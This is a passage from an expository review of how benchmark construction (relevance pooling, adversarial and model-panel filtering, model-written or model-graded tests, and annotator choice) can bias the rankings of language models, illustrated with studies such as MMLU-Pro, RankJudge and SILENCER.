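| NQ (general questions) | 0 | 0.008 |

On NQ, the families mostly found the same documents, so leaving one family out had little effect. Judging the newly found documents removed all 19 swaps, but this is almost true by definition, since a swap here means a difference from the ranking produced when every retrieved document is judged. Judgments have become cheaper since the 1990s. When Nelson and colleagues compared 62 search configurations for a news service, they paid roughly $800 for about 766,000 judgments.

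Judgments from language models are cheap but can be wrong. On TREC-COVID, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different grades to 27% of the documents, although they ranked 89% of system pairs in the same order.

New judgments can also reorder systems that were already in the pool. This can happen with recall, the share of the known relevant documents that a system finds. Suppose system A finds two of two for one query and one of four for another, while B finds one of two and two of four. A's mean recall is 62.5% and B's is 50%. If a new system then finds three more relevant documents for the first query, A's mean falls to 32.5% and B's to 35%, so B leads. This mattered little when Nelson and colleagues added the systems in 500 random orders, because the only pairs that ever changed order on NDCG@10 ended up within 0.001 of each other.

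### Filtering against a single model

Pooling favours the systems that contributed to the pool, whereas filtering items with models usually puts those models at a disadvantage, because builders remove the items they already get right.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an early experiment with filters, used an algorithm called AFLite. One model, the adversary, turns each item into a list of numbers that represents its content. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the data, and uses them to predict the labels of other items. If more than a set share of the classifiers gets an item right, AFLite removes it as too easy. It repeats this on the remaining items until a round removes only a few.

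Phang and colleagues trained the classifiers only on training data and filtered the test items separately. They used each of 18 models as the adversary on four datasets, two for natural language inference and two for common-sense questions, and ran all 18 models on every filtered test.

Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI, one of the inference datasets, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Random guessing among MNLI's three labels would score about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary used, and it changed most on the inference datasets.

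Models did especially badly when they came from the same pretrained model as the adversary. They typically fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The only ones that didn't fall were the weakest, which were already at the bottom. The researchers had trained the adversary and the tested model separately for the task, so the filter must have been selecting for weaknesses that came from the pretrained model they shared.

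The same thing seems to happen when people write items to fool a model. In the later rounds of ANLI, an inference dataset, annotators wrote items to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored at chance on these items, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance.

Filtering also raised the share of items on which human annotators had disagreed, and stronger adversaries raised it further. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but an example shows why filtering would concentrate mislabelled items. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong labels, and the adversary gives the true answer to all 50 and to 90% of the other 950. The filter keeps the 95 items the adversary got wrong, along with the 50 mislabelled ones, because its true answers to those don't match the labels. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to about a third, so a comparison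 on the filtered test depends heavily on how models answer the mislabelled items.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to adversarial filtering. A filter can remove every item that tests a skill the adversary has mastered, even if the skill is essential to the task. It also rewards models for making different errors from the adversary, whether or not they make fewer. If the adversary fails 100 of 1,000 items and the filter keeps exactly those, another model that fails a different 100 gets a perfect score, even though the two models are equally accurate on the full set.

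A filter built around one model may also do little to remove the shortcuts that a stronger model can use. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 11,990 questions from Ukrainian judicial exams with only the options visible. Haiku saw each set of options in eight random orders, and Ovcharov removed the questions that Haiku got right at least five times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

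After correcting for models' preferences for certain answer positions, Ovcharov found that 14 of 18 models scored within about three points of chance when they saw the options without the question. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above chance and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 points above. These scores don't show how much the models rely on the options when they can also see the question. But the filter removed most of the cues that Haiku could have exploited, while leaving many that GPT-5.6 can use.

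### Why a panel member's vote can't help it

Benchmark builders now often use several models to select questions. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, tested 2,200 candidate questions on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1. It kept the 1,013 that at most two of the four models answered correctly, then reviewed them by hand. For 610 of the 1,013, exactly two models were right, so a correct answer from either of the others would have excluded the question.

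Li proves that under such a rule, a model's own vote can never raise its score. For example, a panel of models A, B, C and D might keep an item when fewer than half of them solve it, meaning at most one. Whether A's vote affects an item's selection then depends on how many of B, C and D solve it.

| B, C and D | If A fails | If A succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None succeeds | Kept | Kept |
| Exactly one succeeds | Kept | Removed |
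| Two or three succeed | Removed | Removed |

A's vote matters only in the middle row, where its failures stay in the test and its successes disappear.

For example, suppose there are 100 items that none of B, C and D solves, and A solves 30 of them. On another 40 items, exactly one of the three succeeds, and A solves 20. The panel keeps the first 100 items and the 20 that A failed, so A scores 30 out of 120, or 25%. Now suppose an outside model, U, replaces A on the panel. U also solves 20 of the 40 items, including 10 that A solved. The new panel keeps the first 100 items and the 20 that U failed, which include the other 10 that A solved. A now scores 40 out of 120, or 33.3%, although A is the same model and the test is the same length.

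In general, the amount A gains when U takes its place is

[e × s + l × (1 − s)] / n,

where n is the number of items kept when A votes, e is the number kept only when A votes, l is the number kept only when U votes, and s is A's score when U votes. In the example this is (10 × 1/3 + 10 × 2/3)/120, or 8.3 points. None of the terms can be negative, so the gain can't be either, whatever the panel, the threshold or the items. The proof applies only when builders filter and score with the same answers. If A answers the questions again for the final test, it no longer fixes the sign.

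### How large the penalty is

Li estimated the penalty from stored results on MMLU and on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. For each panel size, Li drew 100 random panels and compared a member's scores under two conditions, one with an outside model in its place on the panel and one with the same outside model in another member's place. With 8 panel members, the penalty was 4.07 points on BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU. It fell to 0.39 points with 96 members on BigCodeBench and to 1.03 with 64 on MMLU, because in a larger panel a single vote decides fewer items.

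A penalty of four to six points is much larger than the gaps between nearly tied models, but some of it comes from luck. If A failed a task by chance, the filter keeps the task, but A may well solve it on another attempt. BigCodeBench allows a partial check because it has two prompt formats, one with a detailed description of the code and one with a short instruction. When panels of eight voted with the answers to one format and Li scored the members on the other, the penalty was 1.24 points instead of 4.05. Across panel sizes and in both directions, about a third of the penalty carried over to the other format. That third probably reflects lasting weaknesses of the models, although the two formats use the same tasks and so aren't independent tests.

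Models from the same family may share lasting weaknesses. For each of seven model families, Li compared two kinds of eight-member panel. The concentrated panel had four members from the family. The spread panel kept one of them and replaced the other three with similarly capable models from other families. Family members that had never voted scored 0.66 points lower with the concentrated panel than with the spread panel, relative to similar models from unaffected families (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). The effect was detectable in every family except Mistral. It is smaller than the one point Li had decided in advance to call material, but it could still reverse a near tie.

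In practice, all the models in a panel can come from one developer. *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts* (2025) used three OpenAI models to screen its questions for superficial cues, and removed 234 of 551 items because at least one of the three had found the answer. Li's result suggests that such a filter could put other OpenAI models at a small disadvantage, but Li studied a different rule on programming tasks, so the size of the effect here is unknown.

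### The MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept

MMLU-Pro removed the original MMLU questions that more than four of a panel of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight were Meta's Llama-2 models. Reviewers later removed more questions, and the release doesn't show which questions each step removed. Li matched the question texts and found that 6,580 of the 14,042 original questions remained after both steps. Stored answers to the original versions were available for many models, so Li could compare their scores on the remaining questions with their scores on the full set.

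Five of the eight filter models had such results. Li compared each with systems of similar overall accuracy that were not used in the filtering. Relative to those systems, the five filter models scored 1.68 points lower on the surviving questions than on all questions (95% interval 1.39 to 1.97). To see how unusual this was, Li calculated the same figure for all 53,130 possible groups of five among 25 systems from outside the panel, and none reached 1.68.

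Results varied widely among the filter models. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, while Yi-6B gained 1.06. On MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which has up to ten options, the filter models lost a similar 1.57 points on average. But 687 of 5,005 comparison groups lost at least as much on that version, so this result is much weaker evidence.

The ranking changed too. Among the five filter models and 70 systems not derived from them, 261 of 2,775 pairs had a different order on the surviving questions. Random sets of questions with the same mix of subjects reversed between 16 and 39 pairs. None of the 261 reversals is established. When Li added 79 models descended from the filter models, 36 reversals were established, and in all 36 the model that fell behind was descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

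### Could scores near chance explain it?

The filter made the test very hard for the weaker models of the time, which offers another explanation. Of the 70 unrelated systems, 31 had scored below 40% on the full set of questions. On the questions the filter kept, they scored between 24.2% and 27.3%, about what guessing among four options gives. When two models score near chance, luck largely determines which one ranks higher. Phang and colleagues had suggested the same reason for their unstable rankings, since their models all scored between 35% and 45% on the hardest inference tests.

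This explains much of the reordering. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than with random sets. Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing the results, so this comparison describes the pattern and was not a planned test.

If difficulty alone explained the changes in ranking, any equally hard set of questions should change the ranking as much. To test this, Li split the unrelated systems into two halves, keeping each family together, and estimated every question's difficulty from the answers of the stronger systems in one half. Li then drew random sets with the same mix of subjects and difficulty as the surviving questions, and counted reversals among models that had not contributed to the estimates. Another group of random sets also matched how often each letter was the correct answer. The ranges in the table cover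 the middle 95% of the random sets.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Reversed on surviving questions | Random sets, same subjects | Also same difficulty | Also same answer letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated systems | 1,191 | 113 | 6–19 | 28–48 | 46–63 |
| Two unrelated systems scoring at least 30% | 241 | 3 | 0–4 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| A filter model and an unrelated system | 350 | 28 | 0–4 | 0–5 | 0–4 |
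| A Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated system | 770 | 315 | 1–9 | 6–18 | 34–44 |

When the two models compared are unrelated, difficulty and answer letters account for perhaps half of the reversals. The letters probably matter because the score of a model that is nearly guessing depends on how often the letter it picks most is correct. These factors explain far less for descendants of Llama-2-7b. Two-fifths of their comparisons changed order, about eight times as many as in a typical set matched on all three features.

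Guessing doesn't easily explain the 36 established reversals either. It can erase a lead, but it doesn't usually put the former leader clearly behind. The most natural explanation is that, because half the panel were Llama-2 models, the selection kept questions that Llama-2 models tend to fail, and their descendants inherited the weakness.

That is still an inference. Li could not rerun the filter with other panel members because the panel's votes are not available. The human reviewers may also have caused some of the pattern. For the stronger systems, the matched sets were still up to about two points easier than the surviving questions, and Li doesn't know which way this moves the counts.

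### Coding subsets and a null result

Li made the same comparison for three subsets of coding benchmarks and found no established reversals. A fixed rule selected the tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Human reviewers kept 500 of 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and only 2 of 276 pairs of systems changed order. Since neither subset used a model filter, these results provide little evidence about panels.

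BigCodeBench-Hard contains 148 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks, selected partly by requiring that fewer than half of a panel of models solve them. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 changed order between the full set and the subset. That is near the top of the range for random subsets of the same size, 615 to 975.

But a set of 148 tasks could easily miss a penalty of one to four points. If two models disagree on 20% of the tasks, the standard error of their gap is 3.7 points, so one must lead by more than 7 points for the difference to be significant, and by even more after correcting for thousands of comparisons. The result rules out large changes in the leaderboard rankings, but it is compatible with the penalties that Li measured on random panels.

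### When the filter keeps the panel's successes

Some filters favour the models used to apply them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *JMedEthicBench*, a safety test, from harmful medical questions in Japanese. To check that the questions were harmful enough, they gave 3,350 candidates to five models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and kept the 1,935 that at least two models refused to answer. Refusing is the right response on this test, so the filter selected questions on which these models tend to do well.

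Li's argument then applies in reverse. When exactly one of the other four models refuses a question, the question stays in the test set if model A also refuses and is removed if A doesn't. If the researchers had scored these same answers, A's effect on the selection could never have lowered its score. But they turned the questions into longer conversations designed to wear down a model's resistance, and mostly tested other versions of the models, so the direction of any bias is uncertain.

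Liu and colleagues checked for such a bias by comparing 15 models from the five families with three from outside, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. On a ten-point safety scale, the outside models averaged 6.17. The Claude and GPT models scored higher, averaging 8.81 and 8.75, but Qwen scored about the same as the outside models (6.27), and Gemini (5.66) and DeepSeek (5.62) scored lower. Liu and colleagues conclude that the high scores of Claude and GPT reflect better safety training rather than the filter. They also point out that Claude Sonnet 4, the only filter model they also ranked, scored lower than Claude Opus 4.1.

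This check is too weak to settle the matter. With only three outside models, the 95% interval for the filter families' advantage runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points. The averages also mix any effect of the filter with real differences in safety. Gemini could have gained a point from the filter and still scored below Grok-4. Claude Opus 4.1 may be safer than Claude Sonnet 4, or may have benefited from being related to a model used in the filter. A better test would be to build conversations from the 1,415 discarded questions as well and see whether the filter families' lead is smaller on those, which would be equivalent to comparing MMLU's surviving questions with the full set.

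### Choosing and naming the panel

The simplest remedy is a larger panel, since each member then decides fewer items. But this doesn't remove the effect of relatives, the other models in the same family. In Li's random panels, relatives lowered a model's score by up to a further quarter of a point on BigCodeBench and up to a further 1.26 points on MMLU. This extra penalty did not shrink along with the model's own penalty, because larger random panels contained more relatives.

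A more varied panel reduces the disadvantage of any one family but may shift some of it to others. When Li spread the places on the panel across more families, those that gained a place usually lost a little, between 0.05 and 0.26 points. Li didn't test whether the resulting ranking was more accurate. Phang and colleagues suggested filtering with several adversaries, but noted that this would take more resources and would still oversample items on which annotators disagree, because every adversary they tried had that effect.

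Builders can also keep the filter models off the leaderboard, or at least report them and their relatives separately. Readers can make this separation themselves if the panel is named, as *ARCH-B* does. Li recommends publishing each panel member's result on every item and the exact selection rule, including how it treats ties. With these and the discarded items, anyone could drop a model from the panel, rebuild the test and see whether that model's rank changes.

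Another option is to choose items with one set of models and rank a different set. Zheng and Yang split the models by owner, chose items using the outputs of one half, and scored the other half. A model's own outputs then can't affect which items it is scored on, but those of related models can, so one company's version of Qwen can still influence the items used to score another company's version.

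## Source-swap experiments: who or what wrote the prompts

A source-swap experiment changes where a test's items come from, whereas a filter study changes which items stay in the test. Researchers run the same models on two versions of a test, score both versions in the same way and compare the rankings. One version might contain questions from real users, and the other might contain questions written by a language model.

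Changing who or what writes the prompts usually changes other things too. A model may write easier questions than people do, or cover different topics, which makes it hard to tell whether the writer or the task changed the ranking. The most informative experiments give both writers the same source material and instructions.

### Translated text in translation tests

Machine translation researchers met this problem early. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition, and to save money its organisers used the same sentence pairs to test translation in both directions. In a Chinese-to-English test, about half of the Chinese sentences came from Chinese news, and the rest were human translations of English news. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original text, so it may be easier to translate. Also, few people need to translate a text back into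 its original language.

*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) compared human ratings of the two halves for systems from the 2017 and 2018 competitions. Average ratings were higher for translated source text in all 16 language directions, by between 1.65 points (Russian to English) and 18.04 points (English to Latvian) on a scale from 0 to 100.

Most of this error was shared across systems. In 24 of 28 competitions, the systems' average ratings on the two halves correlated above 0.93. The lowest correlation was 0.703, for Turkish to English in 2018. Kendall's tau there was 0.4, so 30% of system pairs had opposite orders on the two halves. Graham and colleagues also scored the systems with BLEU, an automatic metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. With BLEU scores, the correlation in the same competition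 was only 0.106.

Some of this disagreement is due to chance, because the two halves contain different sentences. Only a comparison with random halves could isolate the effect of translated text.

Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, studied 17 translation directions over three years. They compared how systems ranked on the full test set with how they ranked on the half originally written in the source language. Some agreement is built in because that half is part of the full set. Most systems that changed rank stayed within a group that the competition's significance test could not separate. For German to English in 2017, the rank correlation (tau) was 0.345 when every change of rank counted, but 0.939 when systems in the same group counted as tied.

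The largest move between groups was in Russian to English in 2016, where a rule-based system from the company PROMT rose from fifth place to a tie for first when only original text was counted. Most systems scored lower on original text than on the full test, but PROMT's scored higher. The translated half of the test had created a differential bias by helping PROMT's rivals but not PROMT.

### The claim of human parity

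In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Its highest-rated version overall was Combo-6. Graham and colleagues split the published ratings by the origin of the Chinese text.

| Origin of the Chinese text | Human translation | Combo-6 | Distinct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in Chinese | 67.1 | 64.3 | 92 |
| Translated from English | 70.0 | 73.8 | 89 |
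| Both | 68.5 | 69.0 | 181 |

The system did better only on text originally written in English. The results for neither half are conclusive. The original evaluation reported at least 1,827 judgments per system, but raters had scored the same few sentences about nine times each, so the judgments are weak evidence of how the system handles other sentences.

Two reassessments in 2018, led by Samuel Läubli and Antonio Toral, used only text originally written in Chinese and showed raters more of the surrounding document. Both found the human translations better, but they used few raters, who often disagreed. Graham and colleagues then calculated that a reliable comparison needed about 385 distinct translations, and collected ratings of roughly 900 for each competitor. Human translation scored significantly higher than Combo-6, at 80.3 to 76.5.

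The parity claim therefore did not hold for this system on this dataset. The rerun changed the source text, the context and the sample size at once, so it can't show how much of the original result came from translated text. The split in the table tests this directly, but on far fewer sentences.

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) replaced the non-English sentences in a translation benchmark with GPT-4o-mini's translations of the English ones. On the original French version, the Helsinki-NLP system led Facebook's NLLB by 88.39 to 87.04 in BLEU. On the new version, NLLB led by 96.75 to 89.40. BLEU scores this high are unusual, so the example is weak evidence about ordinary tests.

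In translated benchmarks for language models, plain translation errors seem to lower all models' scores about equally. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated that without such errors, scores would be about 1 to 4.6 points higher and the ranking of models would remain stable.

### Questions from people and questions from a model

Benchmark builders now often have a language model write the whole test. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used models to write new versions of two reading tests written by people. The new items often followed the original guidelines but were easier for models, though easier items alone don't necessarily change a ranking.

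Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested whether the source of the questions changes how systems rank. The systems search a document collection and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. For each of four collections, they used about 100 questions written by people and 100 written by GPT-4o. When they varied only the search settings, the two sets of questions mostly produced similar rankings. When they varied the language model, the rankings often disagreed, and on some metrics were closer to opposite than to identical.

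GPT-4o was one of the five language models compared, so its questions may have favoured it. But its questions also set a different task from the human-written ones. In one collection, a person asked how many state parks Virginia has, while GPT-4o asked which award an actor had won at a particular film festival in 2009. Van Elburg and colleagues consider both explanations possible. With only five models, each pair ranked in the opposite order lowers tau by 0.2.

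### When models write and grade their own tests

Replacing one model writer with another, while keeping the instructions the same, avoids much of this difficulty. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal et al., 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language direction, all three translated them, and the model that wrote the texts graded the translations from 1 to 6. The main experiments translated into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which have relatively little training text.

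Xu and colleagues ranked the three translations of each text and averaged the ranks, so a lower number is better. They then defined

self-bias = a model's mean rank on its own benchmark − its mean rank on its peers' benchmarks.

A negative value means that the model did better on its own benchmark than on the others. The table averages the four languages.

| Model ranked | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark | Self-bias |
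|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

For Gemini, the average of 1.509 and 1.457 is 1.483, and 1.222 − 1.483 = −0.261. The ranks in each column add up to less than 6, evidently because tied translations share the better rank.

Each model came first on the benchmark it produced, so a buyer who relied on one of these benchmarks could pick any of the three models. Claude came last on the two benchmarks produced by the other models. Of the twelve combinations of model and language, only Gemini on Kurdish showed no self-bias (0.005).

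### Separating the writer from the grader

A model could gain from the texts it writes, from the grades it gives, or from both. To measure the effect of writing alone, Xu and colleagues replaced the models as graders with MetricX-QE, a neural metric that scores a translation against its source text. MetricX-QE and Gemini both come from Google, but a constant preference for Gemini's translations would cancel out because the formula compares Gemini's ranks under the same grader. To measure the effect of grading alone, they had the models grade translations of human-written texts.

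| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing and grading together produced significantly more self-bias than writing alone for all three models, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound. The table fully supports this only for Claude. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, grading alone produced more self-bias than writing and grading together. The grading-only test used different, human-written texts, which may explain the discrepancy, but the effects clearly aren't simply additive. A safer conclusion is that each role can favour the model and that grading usually matters more.

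### Why a model does better on its own texts

Xu and colleagues propose several causes of self-bias. One is that a model may avoid text it can't translate, because the standard instructions ask it to write a reference translation with each text. Removing the references raised the average error score of translations of Bemba texts from 2.73 to 8.49 when Gemini wrote the texts, but only from 3.89 to 4.07 when Claude did. Self-bias on Bemba persisted, going from −0.591 to −0.515 for Gemini, from −0.202 to −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.617 to −0.763 for Claude. Avoiding difficult text therefore can't be the main cause.

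Another proposed cause is repetitive style. The researchers measured similarity with chrF, which scores how many character sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100. For each text, they found the five most similar texts on other topics by each model, including the one that wrote it, and averaged the five scores for each model. GPT-4.1's Bemba texts scored 37.78 against its own other texts, 32.28 against Gemini's and 31.63 against Claude's. In both Bemba and Aymara, all three models wrote texts that were more similar to their own other texts than to those of the other models, even though the instructions asked for varied topics, lengths and styles.

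Some texts were broken, repeating one phrase dozens of times. These made up 22.3% of Gemini's texts in the two languages, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model is better at repairing its own broken text when translating. There is little evidence for this. Of Gemini's 52 broken Aymara texts, Gemini kept the repetition in 47 translations, while GPT-4.1 and Claude each kept it in 49. Broken text might help explain why Claude gained least from writing alone, but Claude had the largest self-bias of the three when it also graded.

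The researchers tested whether repetitive style matters by selecting 50 of each model's 200 texts in three ways and grading the translations with MetricX-QE. The table shows the self-bias that comes only from writing the texts, averaged over Bemba and Aymara.

| Texts selected | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the model's other texts | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
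| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Least similar | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

Self-bias differs significantly between the most and least similar texts for every model. The practical gain from filtering is smaller, because a dataset builder who doesn't filter would use random texts, not the most similar ones. Compared with random texts, choosing the least similar ones removed about a fifth of the self-bias for Gemini and GPT-4.1, but it required writing four times as many texts as needed. When the models also graded, filtering made no significant difference for GPT-4.1, and Claude's self-bias was still −0.600.

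The source language matters more. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias ranged from −0.15 to 0.14 with no consistent sign. All three models wrote varied English text, which had little model-specific style for a translator or grader to benefit from.

Xu and colleagues also had the models write and grade open-ended chat prompts of the kind users submit to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Gemini's self-bias was −0.385 with Bemba prompts and −0.018 with English prompts. GPT-4.1's was −0.218 and −0.205, and Claude's was −0.180 and 0.005. In English and Korean, self-bias was near zero only for Gemini and Claude, though the researchers describe the effect as near zero in both languages. GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.2 in all three languages, so low proficiency in a language doesn't explain it.

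### How far the self-bias formula can be trusted

The formula uses a model's rank on its peers' benchmarks as a stand-in for its true rank, but those benchmarks may be biased too. Suppose three models translate equally well, so each has a mean rank of 2 on a fair test. GPT-4.1 and Claude always come first on their own benchmarks, while Gemini's benchmark is fair. Gemini then has a mean rank of 2 on its own benchmark and 2.5 on each of the others, where it shares second and third place with the remaining model. The formula gives Gemini a self-bias of −0.5, although its benchmark has none.

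With only three models, each peer makes up half of the standard, so this distortion can be large. The results show that the benchmarks disagree in a pattern that favours their makers, but not how biased each one is. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human rankings would be a firmer standard, but they use peers because human evaluation is often not feasible in such languages.

The effect may also look small in widely used languages because the test texts are too easy to reveal a larger preference. When grading translations from Chinese to English, Gemini gave its own 6.000 and the other two models' 5.998, on a scale with a maximum of 6.

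This bias is less likely to change the rankings when the models being compared differ widely in quality. When the three models wrote and graded tests for three weaker open models, every benchmark ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third. The paper still warns against using such benchmarks to compare models of similar strength, although buyers would most want a benchmark for those comparisons.

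### Changing only the writer

An experiment with more models shows more clearly what happens when a model writes a test but doesn't grade it. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge conversations. A writer model produces two conversations about the same document and plants a single flaw, such as a made-up answer, in one of them. The model being tested must identify the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. The instructions to the writer fix the correct answer in advance, so no model has to grade the responses.

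GPT-5.5 wrote the published test and ranked 2nd of 21 models on it. Tang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.7 write a second test from the same pool of documents, with the same instructions and quality checks. GPT-5.5 fell to 7th, and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote neither test, was first on both.

Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.810 with all 21 models and 0.906 without the two writers. About 20 of the 210 model pairs changed order between the rankings. Roughly 12 of the 39 pairs that included a writer changed order (31%), compared with 8 of the other 171 (5%).

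This is strong evidence that a model's rank can depend on whether it wrote the test. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the second test had only 107 usable pairs of conversations, compared with 652 in the first, and had not gone through the same human audit. The cause is also uncertain. A model may recognise the way it plants flaws, or its interpretation of categories such as "evasion" may have shaped the answer key.

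Other swaps have found smaller effects. *UniCode* (2025) tested six models on coding problems written by o4-mini and on 104 problems written by DeepSeek-R1, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.984. Even with a correlation that high, one model could still have gained several points. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) had GPT-4 and an older model, T5, write search queries, and found little or no advantage for search systems built on the model that wrote the queries. In *CSWBench* (2026), a creative-writing test, changing the model that constructed the prompts shifted the scores of twelve models but left their ranking broadly stable.

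A model can even appear to do worse on its own questions. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), a test of knowledge about public policy, GPT-4o gained 7% on the questions it wrote, and Claude lost 15% on its own. Claude may have written harder questions. Llama-4, which wrote none, scored between 82% and 89% depending on which model wrote the questions.

### Comparing with a human-made test

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with peer averages by using human-made benchmarks as the standard. It divides a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test, so that an easy test doesn't look like bias. If a model scores 66% on a test it generated and the group averages 60%, its relative score is 1.10. If its accuracy on the human-made test equals the group's average, its relative score there is 1.00, and its self-bias is the difference, 0.10.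 A positive number here means that the bias favors the model.

Across seven models that wrote their own questions and answer keys, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in general language understanding. Three further swaps each changed one part of the test to find the source of this bias.

| What the model supplies | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of human-written questions | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
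| The content of the questions | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| The answer key to human-written questions | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |

The answer key accounts for 67% of the sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. If a model puts 12 in the key for a problem whose correct answer is 15, it gets the point when it answers 12 again in the test, while a better model that answers 15 is marked wrong. As in the translation study, the model gained more from deciding what counts as correct than from writing the text.

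These percentages are rough. The three effects in mathematics add up to 0.137, more than the 0.103 they are meant to explain, so they must overlap. To isolate the effect of content, the experiment used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators to reword and answer the questions, which could add errors. Yuan and colleagues also found signs of contamination in the human-made standard, so it isn't neutral either and makes the affected models' self-bias look too small.

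### Mixing writers

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, also called Silencer, has several models write the tests. The models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and recheck their answer keys against one another's answers. Silencer then combines the resulting tests, giving more weight to those whose scores agree with the combined scores. Because changing the weights changes the combined scores, it repeats this step until the weights stabilize.

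Silencer cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009, averaged over three tasks and two ways of generating questions. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. In mathematics, with the stronger of the two generation methods, pooling topics, rewording and rechecking lowered self-bias only from 0.1205 to 0.1002. Mixing the writers' questions in equal parts reduced it to 0.0218, and adding the weights lowered it further to 0.0140. Most of this improvement comes from mixing, which any benchmark builder can do without the rest of the procedure.

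Adding writers reduces self-bias. With equal mixing, it fell from 0.031 with three writers to 0.008 with seven. Self-bias stayed at 0.021 when the same writers supplied 200 questions per subtask instead of 50.

Mixing questions from several models reduces each writer's advantage because each contributes a smaller share of the test. A model outside the group may still be at a disadvantage, because its competitors wrote every question. The higher correlation with human-made tests is reassuring on this point, since the reference models included nine that wrote no questions.

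Benchmark builders can also limit how much the question writer decides. *SOMA* (2026), a test of video understanding, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write its questions and also ranked that model. The model only filled in fixed templates, and the right and wrong options came from existing annotations of the videos. The builders also removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash and at least one of three other models could answer without the video. Such a filter tends to disadvantage the models used in it, but this won't necessarily cancel any advantage Gemini 2.5 Flash gets from writing the questions.

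## Relabelling studies: how the choice of human annotators affects rankings

People still write many test items and judge many outputs, and both roles can bias a comparison. Item writers decide what the models must answer, and a model may have learned a writer's habits from earlier items. Annotators, who label or compare outputs, decide which model gets credit. To study the annotators' effect, researchers keep the items and outputs the same and change the annotator pool, the group of people recruited to judge the outputs.

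### Items from a few prolific writers

Benchmark builders often hire a small group of reliable workers, a few of whom write most of the items. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets that record who wrote each item. They trained BERT, then a standard language model, with and without a code identifying each item's writer.

| Dataset | Items | Writers | Accuracy without the code | With the code |
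|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12), but the other two gains are significant. Knowing the writer helps if, for example, one person tends to make the longest option the correct one. BERT could also learn to recognise some prolific writers from their text alone, so it didn't necessarily need the code.

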